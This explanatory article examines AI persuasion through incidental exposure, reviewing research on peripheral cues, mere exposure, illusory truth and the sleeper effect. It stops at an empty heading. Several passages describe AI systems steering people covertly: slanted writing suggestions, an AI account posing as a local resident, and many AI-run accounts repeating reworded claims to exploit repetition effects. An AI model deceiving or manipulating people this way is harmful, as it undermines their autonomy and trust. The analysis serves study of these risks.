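# AI persuasion that works through incidental exposure rather than argument

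## Persuasion with and without argument

AI persuasion is change in what people believe, want or do that comes from contact with an artificial intelligence system. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write fluent prose on request. Companies now build them into chatbots, word processors, search engines, online shops and social media. Psychologists studied persuasion long before such systems existed, and much of their work distinguishes between people changing their minds because they have thought about the reasons somebody gave them and people following a famous name, a confident tone or the look of a page, with little thought about the reasons.

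Overt persuasion is a conversation or message plainly devoted to changing someone's mind. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to argue with her about a carbon tax knows what the conversation is for, reads the arguments and answers them. Overt persuasion can work. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a debate experiment with 820 people in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about its opponent, raised the odds of a change of opinion by 81.7 percent relative to human debaters.

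A man writing to a colleague about the same tax might use a program that offers to finish his sentences. The suggestions lean against the tax, and he accepts some of them while thinking mostly about getting the email sent. Nobody has argued with him, but he has met a view of the tax through incidental exposure, which means meeting a message while doing something else, without seeking it or paying close attention to it. If the program's maker tilted the suggestions on purpose and didn't disclose it, this is also stealth persuasion, which means steering people through a tool they use for other purposes, without telling them.

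### Attention, reasons and intent

The writing tool differs from the debating chatbot in three ways. The man pays little attention to the message, the message gives him no reasons, and he does not know that anyone is steering him. Each of these features can occur without the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

Persuasion can lack any one of three things while having the other two: the audience's attention, reasons, and a known source and intent. A commuter glances at a poster that sets out five arguments for a carbon tax under a political party's name. The poster gives reasons and its intent is obvious, but the commuter isn't attending to it. A football fan watches every second of a labelled advertisement in which a player he admires drinks a certain brand of cola. He knows what the company wants, but it has given him no reason to prefer the drink. A woman on a neighbourhood forum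 carefully reads a long, well-argued post from an account that poses as a local resident but belongs to a lobby group's AI system. She doesn't know who is talking to her or why.

The separation matters because evidence about one feature does not carry over to another. Results from attentive readers who were deceived about an argument's author are weak evidence about people who barely read. Remedies differ too, since a label can reveal hidden intent but does not help a reader who never looks at it. A writing tool may also favor one side without anyone intending it, because its training text did.

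### The claim and its rival

Some people hold that unnoticed influence is the main risk from AI persuasion. The strongest form of this view is about total effect. Few people will debate politics with a machine, and those who do are on their guard, but nearly everyone writes, searches, shops and scrolls. If AI systems shift each of these inattentive people very slightly, the combined effect may exceed that of the large shifts a chatbot produces in a few willing debaters.

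Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan come close to this position in *Can AI persuade us?*, a University of Bath piece for policymakers. They suggest that the primary risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than in how persuasive each message is, since modestly persuasive messages could still do harm in large volumes. But their argument is about volume, and they leave open whether the audience is paying attention. The full claim adds that inattention does little to prevent influence.

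The rival view is that the content of a message, once someone takes it in, matters far more to persuasion than anything surrounding it. In a classic statement of this view, the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen in 1981 called the neglect of message content "probably the most serious problem in communication and persuasion research". They believed strongly that communicators gain much more by improving what a message contains than by adjusting the credibility or attractiveness of whoever delivers it. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) quotes this passage and reports an experiment designed to show when the view holds and when it does not. Applied to AI, the view would make chatbots that argue well the main concern and slanted suggestions a minor one.

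Comparing the two views requires a common unit, because studies record opinions on different scales, such as 0 to 100 or 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the average shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Suppose that support for the carbon tax averages 50 on the 0-to-100 scale, with an SD of 25, and that people who have used a tilted tool average 52. The effect is 2 ÷ 25, or 0.08 SD. A study with a 1-to-7 scale and an SD of 1.5 would find the same effect if opinions moved by 0.12 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, and a shift of 0.4 SD moves them to about the 66th.

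With effects in this form, the sum in the claim becomes a product. Let *r* be the reach of a message, the share of a population that meets it at all. Let *d* be its average effect, in SD, on the people it reaches, and let *s* be its persistence, the share of that shift which remains at some later date. In a population of *N* people, *rN* meet the message, and their shifts add up to *rN* × *d* at first and *rN* × *d* × *s* later. Dividing by *N* gives the average over everybody:

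average influence = *r* × *d* × *s*

Usually *s* is between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 in the sleeper effect, where a message's influence grows after a reason to distrust it stops affecting people.

Invented numbers can illustrate how similar the average effects of the two kinds of persuasion can be. Suppose 2 percent of adults debate a chatbot about the tax, move by 0.40 SD and keep half of that shift a month later. The average shift across all adults is then 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.004 SD. Suppose also that 60 percent use a tilted writing tool, move by 0.03 SD and keep a quarter of that shift. The average is then 0.60 × 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.0045 SD, which is slightly larger. The tool reaches thirty times as many people as the chatbot. It would need to reach about twenty-seven times as many to have the same average effect, because the debate moves each person about thirteen times as far and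 twice the share of that shift remains after a month.

The product is correct by definition as long as *d* and *s* describe the people reached, but paid laboratory volunteers may not represent those people well. It also adds up shifts with their signs, so two tools that lean in opposite directions cancel out even if both have changed many minds. It leaves out whatever people pass on to their friends afterwards.

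### The elaboration likelihood model

How much inattentive people change their views, and for how long, is a question for psychology. The best-known theory that applies to it is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain conflicting experimental results. By the 1970s, researchers had found that almost every feature of a message they studied, such as an expert source, raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains that the same feature affects persuasion differently depending on how much the audience is thinking.

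Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about information relevant to an issue, in which people recall what they already know, test the arguments against it and draw a conclusion. Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the outcome affects them, when they feel responsible for the judgment, or when they enjoy thinking (a trait psychologists call "need for cognition"). Ability depends on factors such as background knowledge, the clarity of the message and freedom from distraction. In Petty and Cacioppo's example of a proposed tax reform, one citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own return under the new rules, while another supports the plan because the Secretary of the Treasury seems trustworthy.

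Most people fall somewhere between these two, and Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration as a continuum. Toward the high end, attitudes change by the central route, through thinking about the reasons in a message, and toward the low end they change by the peripheral route, through simple cues or feelings with little thought about the reasons. A peripheral cue is any feature other than the quality of the reasons that sways the judgment, such as the source's status, the length of the message or the number of people who seem to agree. As people become less motivated or less able to think about a message, cues influence them more relative to arguments.

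The peripheral route can take effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice test and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and "c" has come up twice already, so he should try "b". He may be thinking hard, but not about the subject. Of the three features above, then, the peripheral route mainly involves the absence of reasons, and low attention is only one possible cause. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that, at the very bottom of the continuum, a person's attitude may change without his noticing if a strong feeling becomes attached to a position he has neither the wish nor the ability to think about.

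Whether a piece of content works as a cue or an argument depends on the reader. Their example is an imaginary cigarette advertisement with a couple on horseback in the mountains and a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand. For a smoker over fifty who worries about tar, the list may contain real arguments. A teenager who does not smoke sees only that there are many reasons. For a teenage smoker who mostly wants to look tough, the horses are the relevant information.

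AI products also combine the central and peripheral routes. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a chatbot can invite scrutiny with explanations and counterarguments while its fluency, quick replies and confident tone act as cues to expertise. A debate with a chatbot can therefore persuade partly through the peripheral route, and a skimmed search summary can persuade partly through the central route if it contains a reason that the reader remembers.

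### The exam experiment

The experiment that Petty and colleagues published in 1981 is still the clearest demonstration of the two routes. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was collecting policy proposals, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings of them for possible broadcast on campus radio. Each student then heard a recording of the same man arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Students were unlikely to welcome this proposal.

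The experiment varied three things. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, and so affect them, and half that they would come in ten years. Half heard strong arguments based on data (at other universities, such exams had reversed a decline in achievement scores), and the rest heard weak ones based on opinion and anecdote (a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post). Half were told that the tape drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and the others that it came from a class at a local high school. A separate group of 18 students gave their opinion without hearing the tape.

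The table shows average attitudes toward the exam in standardised units, which one can read roughly as SDs. Higher numbers mean more support.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |
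| No message | −0.18 | |

When the students themselves might have to take the exam, strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones by about 1.1 units, averaged over the two sources, and the choice of source made a difference of only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the advantage of strong arguments shrank to about 0.3 and the advantage of the expert source grew to about 0.7. Both changes were statistically reliable. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann later found the same pattern with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Celebrity endorsers mattered more to readers with little stake in the product, and good arguments mattered more to readers with a larger stake.

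On this evidence, Fishbein and Ajzen were right only about people with something at stake. Petty and colleagues suspected that cues seemed to matter in so many studies because researchers had long tested persuasion on topics of no consequence to the audience.

This supports the claim about inattentive millions less than it appears to. Only two of the eight groups ended up reliably more favourable than students who had heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to sit. Among students with nothing at stake, the gap between the sources arose partly because the non-expert made them less favourable. These results are only a reason for caution, because with about eighteen students to a group, the comparison with the no-message group could easily have missed a real effect.

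A larger difficulty is that nobody in the experiment was inattentive in the everyday sense. The students sat in cubicles with headphones on and a rating task to do, and those with nothing at stake recalled as many of the arguments as those who cared. The groups differed in whether they bothered to evaluate what they had heard. A person who half-sees a suggestion while typing gives it even less thought, and may not register its source at all.

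The number of arguments can also serve as a cue. Shelly Chaiken (1980) had found a pattern similar to the 1981 one and used it to develop the heuristic-systematic model, in which people either examine a message thoroughly or apply rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". In her study, involved listeners changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while uninvolved listeners changed theirs more when the speaker was likable. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them, so they held the number at eight and varied the quality.

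In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo tested this objection in an experiment, again with an exam due either next year or in ten years. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that participants who seemed to be judging by rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. A Japanese summary of the 1984 study, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let us distinguish the quality and the number of arguments"), adds that quality was decisive for participants with a stake in the outcome. Adding strong arguments made them more likely to agree, while adding weak ones made them less likely to.

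A message full of reasons can therefore persuade people who never examine them. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) quotes the 1984 paper's rule of thumb as "the more arguments, the better". Language models produce arguments in bulk at almost no cost, and their information-dense prose may sway readers who skim as well as those who read carefully.

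### One route or two

A difference in how easy the cue and the arguments are to take in, rather than two separate routes, could explain the results of experiments like this. In 1981 the cue was a short statement about who had written the report, and the arguments filled the tape that followed. An unmotivated listener could catch the statement without following the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reviewed thirteen prominent studies from the two-route tradition and judged that the cue was easier to take in than the arguments in all of them, and it also came earlier in most.

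Kruglanski and Thompson propose instead that persuasion is a single process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever they accept as evidence. Suppose Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that the coolant freon destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be banned. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, and is persuaded by Smith's statement about freon. Another believes that experts are right, and is persuaded by Smith's reputation. Petty and Cacioppo would say that the two listeners were persuaded by different routes, but in Kruglanski and Thompson's account both reason in the same way, from a general belief and a particular fact, and only the contents differ.

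To test this, they made the expertise cue long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a man who supported a comprehensive exam, then the same letter from him with six arguments. In one version of the résumé he had worked on university curricula, and in the other on physical education for primary school children. On a scale from −4 to 4, students whose own university might adopt the exam rated it 0.22 after the expert's résumé and −0.95 after the other. Students at no risk of the exam showed no reliable difference (−0.54 and −0.01). This pattern was the reverse of the 1981 result.

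In a follow-up with only students for whom the stakes were high, keeping a nine-digit number in mind eliminated the expert's advantage. In a further experiment, which compared the full résumé with a two-sentence version, the effect of the distraction depended on the résumé's length.

The article drew fifteen commentaries, including one by Petty and colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. Petty and Cacioppo can reply from their own definitions. They define an argument as any information in a message that helps a person judge the merits as she sees them, so a detailed record of a man's work on curricula, carefully read, might well qualify. But if a cue becomes an argument whenever people think about it, the 1981 pattern is hard to contradict.

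The dispute matters less for incidental exposure than its intensity suggests, because on either account, the information that influences people with little motivation is short and simple and comes early. A three-word suggestion or the top item in a list fits that description well.

The model has also had trouble with replication. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated a 1983 study in which Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that argument quality affects people high in need for cognition more. The replication's 2,365 participants again found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably change the size of the difference. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

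Petty and Cacioppo answered that the procedure had flaws. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs one. The replicators then reran this new study at nine sites with 1,219 people (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). The pattern appeared under the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated (f² = 0.025, meaning that the variation in attitudes it explained was about a fortieth of the variation left unexplained). The replicators could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one.

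The interaction between thinking and argument quality seems to be real but small, at least when differences in how much people think come from personality. Many Labs 3 did not rerun the exam experiment, which changed the stakes directly and may well have been the stronger test. Still, the large gaps in the 1981 table come from groups of about eighteen students, so it would be unwise to expect gaps that large among search engine users.

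### How long the influence lasts

Petty and Cacioppo's last postulate bears most directly on the claim. They predict that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed by the peripheral route. Someone who weighs an argument draws on her knowledge of the subject repeatedly, each time tying the new attitude more firmly to other things she remembers. Someone who relies on a cue may draw on that knowledge once, or never. The person who weighed the argument is also likely to feel surer of her opinion because she worked for it, and people act more readily on opinions they are sure of.

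If this is right, wide reach adds less influence than it seems to. In the product *r* × *d* × *s*, the prediction lowers *s* for the same people who make *r* large. If users of the imaginary writing tool kept a tenth of their shift instead of a quarter, its average influence would fall from 0.0045 to 0.0018 SD, less than half the chatbot's. The effect on behaviour is smaller still, because a weak attitude that lasts may never lead to a vote or a purchase.

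The evidence for the prediction has gaps. In a 1985 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker gave students either strong arguments from a prestigious source or weak arguments from a source without prestige. Ten to fourteen days later, the difference in attitude between these groups had lasted only among students with a stake in the issue. Kruglanski and Thompson object that the source and the arguments varied together, so the experiment cannot show which of them those students were thinking about. They suspect that careful thought makes an attitude last, whatever the thought is about. That would do little to support the claim, since people who come across a message in passing do not think carefully about any part of it.

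Petty and Cacioppo allow an exception that could help persuasion through incidental exposure. An attitude based on a cue may last if the person encounters the message and the cue often enough, and constant reminders, like those that advertisers and political campaigns pay for, may be enough to get people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Repetition may also affect liking and belief directly. A person who opens the same writing tool or search engine many times a day gets such reminders by using it.

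Timing can have the same effect, because a preference only has to last until the person chooses. A shopper who buys within a minute of seeing a recommendation has had no time to forget it. Petty and Cacioppo add that after people vote or buy, they have more reason to think about what they chose and know more about it, so they may later find reasons for a preference that began with a cue.

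## Repetition and familiarity

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to find a statement truer after repeated exposure, which is called the illusory truth effect. Either effect can occur without the other. A woman who keeps seeing the name of a new soft drink beside her search results may warm to the drink without believing anything about it. She may also come to accept a repeated claim, such as that a carbon tax would cost the average family $2,000 a year, without liking the idea any better. Neither effect requires anyone to weigh an argument, so both could work on people who are barely paying attention.

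### Familiarity and liking

The standard experiments on liking come from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, whose 1968 monograph *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* gave the effect its name. He began with correlations, such as American students preferring the countries, trees and vegetables whose names appear most often in print. These could not show whether exposure caused liking or liking caused exposure, since growers may plant many roses because people like them.

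In his first experiment, Zajonc told 72 people that they were helping with a study of how to pronounce foreign words. They saw made-up "Turkish" words on cards for about two seconds each and repeated them after the experimenter. Each word appeared 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then said that the words were adjectives and asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how good they thought each word's meaning was. They also rated two words they had never seen. He rotated which words appeared at each frequency across participants, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. Each of the twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen it often. The effect also appeared for eleven of twelve imitation Chinese characters, which people only looked at, and for nine of twelve yearbook photographs of male students, whom people rated for likability.

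On average, people rated items they had never seen between 2.56 and 2.79, slightly below the neutral point of 3. Zajonc suspected that anything new provokes some wariness, which fades with each harmless encounter. In another experiment, he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and found that people reacted less each time a word was repeated, until the reaction levelled off after seven or eight exposures.

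Liking rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five adds as much as going from five to twenty-five. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, since ten more encounters hardly matter for a word someone has already met a thousand times. By the same logic, repetition should help an unknown brand or candidate much more than a famous one.

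Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, combined two decades of this research. Across 208 experiments, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, or a difference of about 0.54 SD. Montoya and colleagues (2017) re-examined the effect using 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose and then fell for things people see, but not for things they hear. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, put the peak in that analysis at about 62 exposures. *Headlines win elections*, which reports that fictitious news coverage altered voting in an experiment, gives much lower figures, with a reliable effect at about 10 presentations and possible reversals for some kinds of material from about 30. Someone who encounters a slogan twice a day passes all of these numbers within five weeks, but laboratories usually pack the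 exposures into one sitting, where boredom probably sets in sooner.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people need to notice the exposure. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second. People could not tell which shapes they had seen, yet they tended to prefer them. *Exposure Is Not Enough*, however, reports that faces became more pleasant with repetition when people could see them (*d* = 0.86) but not when the experimenters kept the faces out of awareness (*d* = 0.06). *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes six experiments in which liking grew more when people mentally rehearsed what they had seen. Even exposure to visible faces does not always increase liking, and The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, has covered a study that found no effect.

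This evidence counts against subliminal influence, but AI products rarely depend on it, since users can plainly see a suggested phrase or a top-ranked product. Users may not realize that seeing it affects them, and nothing in these results suggests that they must realize this to be affected. The rehearsal experiments do imply that a glance will have less effect than a closer look.

### Familiarity and belief

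Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) discovered the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, college students rated how sure they were that 60 plausible but obscure statements were true. One false statement was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials. The same 20 statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a 7-point scale, with increases for both true and false statements, while ratings of the other statements did not change.

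The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A statement is easier to read the second time. As *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains, people are more sensitive to a feeling than to where it came from, so they take the ease as a sign of truth. Text in easily readable colours can have the same effect without repetition. The inference is often sensible, because in daily life familiar statements are true more often than not. Researchers have reversed the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

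Under the referential theory, a newer account, each encounter with a statement strengthens the links in memory between its concepts, and people judge a statement truer when its parts fit together in what they remember. This is compatible with the fluency account, since well-linked ideas are also easier to process. But the referential theory also requires the repetitions to agree in meaning, which matters if an AI rewrites a claim each time it appears.

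*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results have gone unpublished. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that one earlier exposure to a statement raised how true people judged it to be by an average of 0.37 SD. The estimate for news headlines was only 0.17 SD, perhaps because readers are more suspicious of headlines than of trivia.

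These figures are not directly comparable with a shift on a single opinion question, because participants in such studies usually rate many statements and the SD describes how much their averages differ. Averages vary less than single answers, so dividing the same shift in points by this SD gives a larger effect. An effect of 0.37 SD on trivia should therefore not go directly into the product *r* × *d* × *s* as a change in someone's view of the carbon tax.

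The effect of repetition on belief depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 SD when people had only read or listened, 0.42 SD when they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.10 SD, which is not reliably different from zero, when they had judged whether it was true. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* shows the same contrast for news headlines. People later judged repeated headlines more accurate than new ones if they had first rated them for interest, but not if they had first rated them for truthfulness.

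Incidental exposure resembles the conditions in which repetition had larger effects, since hardly anyone writing an email stops to check a suggested phrase. This is the best support in the repetition research for the claim about millions of inattentive people. But it doesn't show that less attention always means more influence. Statements shown for more than five seconds seemed to gain more from repetition than those shown more briefly, although that result weakened under some of the assumptions Ye and colleagues tried. Judging accuracy also seems to protect people for only about two days.

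Knowledge protects people from the effects of repetition less than one might expect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to accept the claim that a sari is the skirt worn by Scots, even if they could name the kilt when asked. Knowledge seems to help when something prompts people to use it, such as an experimenter asking them to act as fact-checkers. Political commitment doesn't prevent the effect either, since repetition also made climate-sceptical claims more believable to people who accept climate science.

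The effect can last for weeks and perhaps months. In a meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, it averaged 0.46 SD when people were tested immediately and 0.25 SD when they were tested more than a week later. These averages come from different experiments, so they don't show how much the effect fades in the same people, and the meta-analysis found no steady decline with time. Lyons (2023) found the effect in three national surveys of Americans who rated political headlines about two weeks apart. It was strongest among people over 60, but the differences by age were small.

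### Repeated fake headlines

*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) tested repetition with political news rather than trivia. It used real and invented headlines from around the 2016 US election, laid out as Facebook posts. In the main experiment, 949 people saw twelve headlines and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, they rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, the accuracy of those headlines and twelve new ones.

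Pennycook and colleagues found that people rated fake headlines they had already seen as more accurate than new ones, with average ratings of 1.77 and 1.65. The number of people who on average judged the fake headlines accurate rose from 38 to 73. The effect also appeared among people whose politics the headlines contradicted, and it persisted when the researchers counted only headlines that participants did not remember seeing. For half of the participants, the fake headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. The tag lowered belief somewhat, but repetition still raised it by about as much as it did without the tag.

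In another experiment, some participants returned after a week and rated fake headlines at 1.60 if they were new, 1.66 if they had seen them once and 1.70 if they had seen them twice.

These results can be read as alarming or reassuring. Seeing a fake headline once before nearly doubled the share of participants who believed it, but only from 4 percent to 8 percent. Real headlines had an average rating of 2.67 and fake ones 1.71, so the difference in content had about eight times the effect of having seen a fake headline before. This seems to support Fishbein and Ajzen's view that content matters most.

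Pennycook and colleagues also tested statements that almost nobody believes, such as "The earth is a perfect square", and found that repetition had no effect. Ratings of these statements were close to the bottom of the scale, where a small change would be hard to detect, and a later study by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook did find an effect for implausible statements. Even if repetition does fail for such statements, most persuasive claims are far more plausible.

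Belief may also change without affecting what people intend to do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* describes an experiment with invented headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. People rated anti-vaccine headlines at 2.56 for accuracy after several exposures and 2.18 after one, but their intentions to get vaccinated did not change.

### When more repetition stops helping

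Most illusory truth experiments repeat a statement once or twice. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of many more repetitions. In their second experiment, 57 young Americans spent about an hour rating how interesting they found true but obscure facts, each shown 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later they rated the truthfulness of these and some new facts on a scale from 1 to 6. The last column of the table shows the change in average truth rating from the row above, divided by the number of additional exposures.

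| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating | Gain per added exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.64 | |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 0.017 |

The first exposure raised belief by 0.62 points. The next eight together added 0.52, and the eighteen after that added 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. As with liking, a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

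Suppose that a claim can be shown 27 times in all, and that belief responds as it did in this experiment. Showing the claim to one person 27 times raises that person's belief by 4.87 − 3.64, or 1.23 points. Showing it once each to 27 people raises belief by 27 × 0.62, or about 16.7 points in total, which is nearly fourteen times as much. In terms of the earlier product, it is better to use exposures to increase *r* than *d*, at least until everyone has seen the claim once. A widely used AI tool can therefore get most of the effect of repetition without repeating itself much.

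Repetition can also backfire when people see a purpose behind it. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which readers saw a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme that stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition directly increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the speaker and, in turn, their belief in the claim. Similarly, Schmidt and Eisend's meta-analysis of advertising research found that attitudes improved up to about ten exposures and then declined.

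### Outside the laboratory

Two advertising experiments come close to everyday incidental exposure. Shapiro, MacInnis and Heckler (1997), in *The Effects of Incidental Ad Exposure on the Formation of Consideration Sets*, had people read a magazine on a computer screen while advertisements appeared to one side and a task kept their attention on the text. They were later more likely to consider buying the advertised product, even when they did not remember the advertisement. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, flashed banners above an article that students were reading, and the students liked a banner better if it had appeared more often. Both experiments measured preferences soon after exposure, and neither measured what people went on to buy.

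Most election lawn signs carry little more than a name, and drivers see them in passing, so their effect on votes is a test of incidental exposure. Green, Krasno and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Lawn Signs on Vote Outcomes*, worked with four American campaigns to plant signs in randomly chosen voting precincts, then compared the official results with those in other precincts. Pooled over the four contests, the signs raised the vote share of the side that planted them by between one and two percentage points. That could decide a close local race, though the estimate is uncertain.

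In laboratory experiments, Kam and Zechmeister (2013, *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*) found that exposure to a candidate's name raised support largely because people inferred that a familiar candidate had a realistic chance of winning, so mere liking may not explain the effect. The advantage disappeared once people learned who the incumbent was. A familiar name seems to matter when voters have little other information.

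Voters in presidential elections have plenty of information about the candidates. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants were randomly assigned to watch campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a 5-point scale, or roughly 0.03 standard deviations if such ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The effect on voting intentions, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically reliable. The effects varied little with who made the advertisement, what it contained or who watched it.

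These participants paid more attention to the advertisements than most viewers at home would, so the effect is probably smaller for messages that people only half see. However, Americans in 2016 had already seen or heard about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump thousands of times. If the logarithmic curve holds, one more advertisement should have almost no effect for such familiar candidates, but it could have much more for a little-known county commissioner. The lawn-sign and campaign results are consistent with this pattern, although they differ in too many other ways to prove it. The pattern suggests that incidental influence from AI will be greatest on matters people have heard little about, such as an obscure ballot measure or a new product.

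### Many wordings and many apparent sources

A campaign that once paid to print one slogan a million times can now cheaply use a language model to express the same claim in a million ways, each suited to the page or conversation where it appears. The illusory truth effect appears to persist when a claim is reworded. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 SD for statements repeated in different words and 0.36 SD for exact repeats. Only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording, and the difference was not statistically reliable, so these results do not establish that paraphrase works better.

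Variation might also prevent the reaction that Koch and Zerback observed. Readers are more likely to notice repetition when a sentence occurs seven times in one interview than when a claim appears in a search summary, then a product description, then posts from several AI-run accounts. If the sources look independent, many people also seem to agree with the claim, which acts as a peripheral cue. Varied wording might delay boredom too, but it probably cannot remove the flattening in the table, which would occur whenever a claim is already so easy to process that repetition makes it only slightly easier.

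All of this is extrapolated from experiments with human-written statements. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people many AI-written versions of the same claim and measured how their belief changed as they saw more of them. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues cannot answer this question, because their search ended in February 2025, they did not record who or what had written the statements, and they excluded studies that showed a statement more than once before the test. The closest experiment ran for eight weeks and used a chatbot that argued covertly. People who had more exposure to the chatbot did not change their views more.

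## The sleeper effect and labels on AI-written messages

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in a message's influence. It begins with a discounting cue, information that gives people a reason to distrust the message. Someone might dismiss an article against a carbon tax on learning that an oil company paid for it, then remember the article's figures a month later without thinking of the oil company. If the words "written by AI" act as a discounting cue, a label could protect readers at first but stop working once they no longer connect it with the message.

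### A disputed effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied films, such as *The Battle of Britain*, that the US Army showed to its soldiers. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks after a showing. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was wider after nine weeks. Hovland suspected that viewers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, and had later forgotten the source but not the content.

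In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the idea that a message can gain influence as people forget its source. They used articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines, which they credited to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The articles credited to trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first but later lost influence, while the others held steady or gained slightly. But Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* that people could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked, so forgetting could not be the whole explanation.

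Later researchers often failed to find the effect. Noel Capon and James Hulbert concluded in 1973 that it was too unreliable to be worth pursuing, and Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald concluded much the same in 1974 after running their own experiments. Thomas Cook, Charles Gruder and others replied that most of these studies were not fair tests. A sleeper effect can appear only if the message would persuade people by itself and the cue is strong enough to cancel that persuasion at first. When Gruder's group met both conditions in 1978, persuasion in one of their experiments rose by 0.44 SD.

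Gillig and Greenwald had also given people the discounting cue before the message. In 17 experiments that Greenwald published with Anthony Pratkanis and others in 1988, the sleeper effect appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. In the last experiment, people read a case against a four-day working week. When a disclaimer followed it, persuasion later rose by 0.23 SD for a short version and 0.30 SD for a long one. When the disclaimer came first, persuasion fell by 0.08 SD.

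### Two explanations

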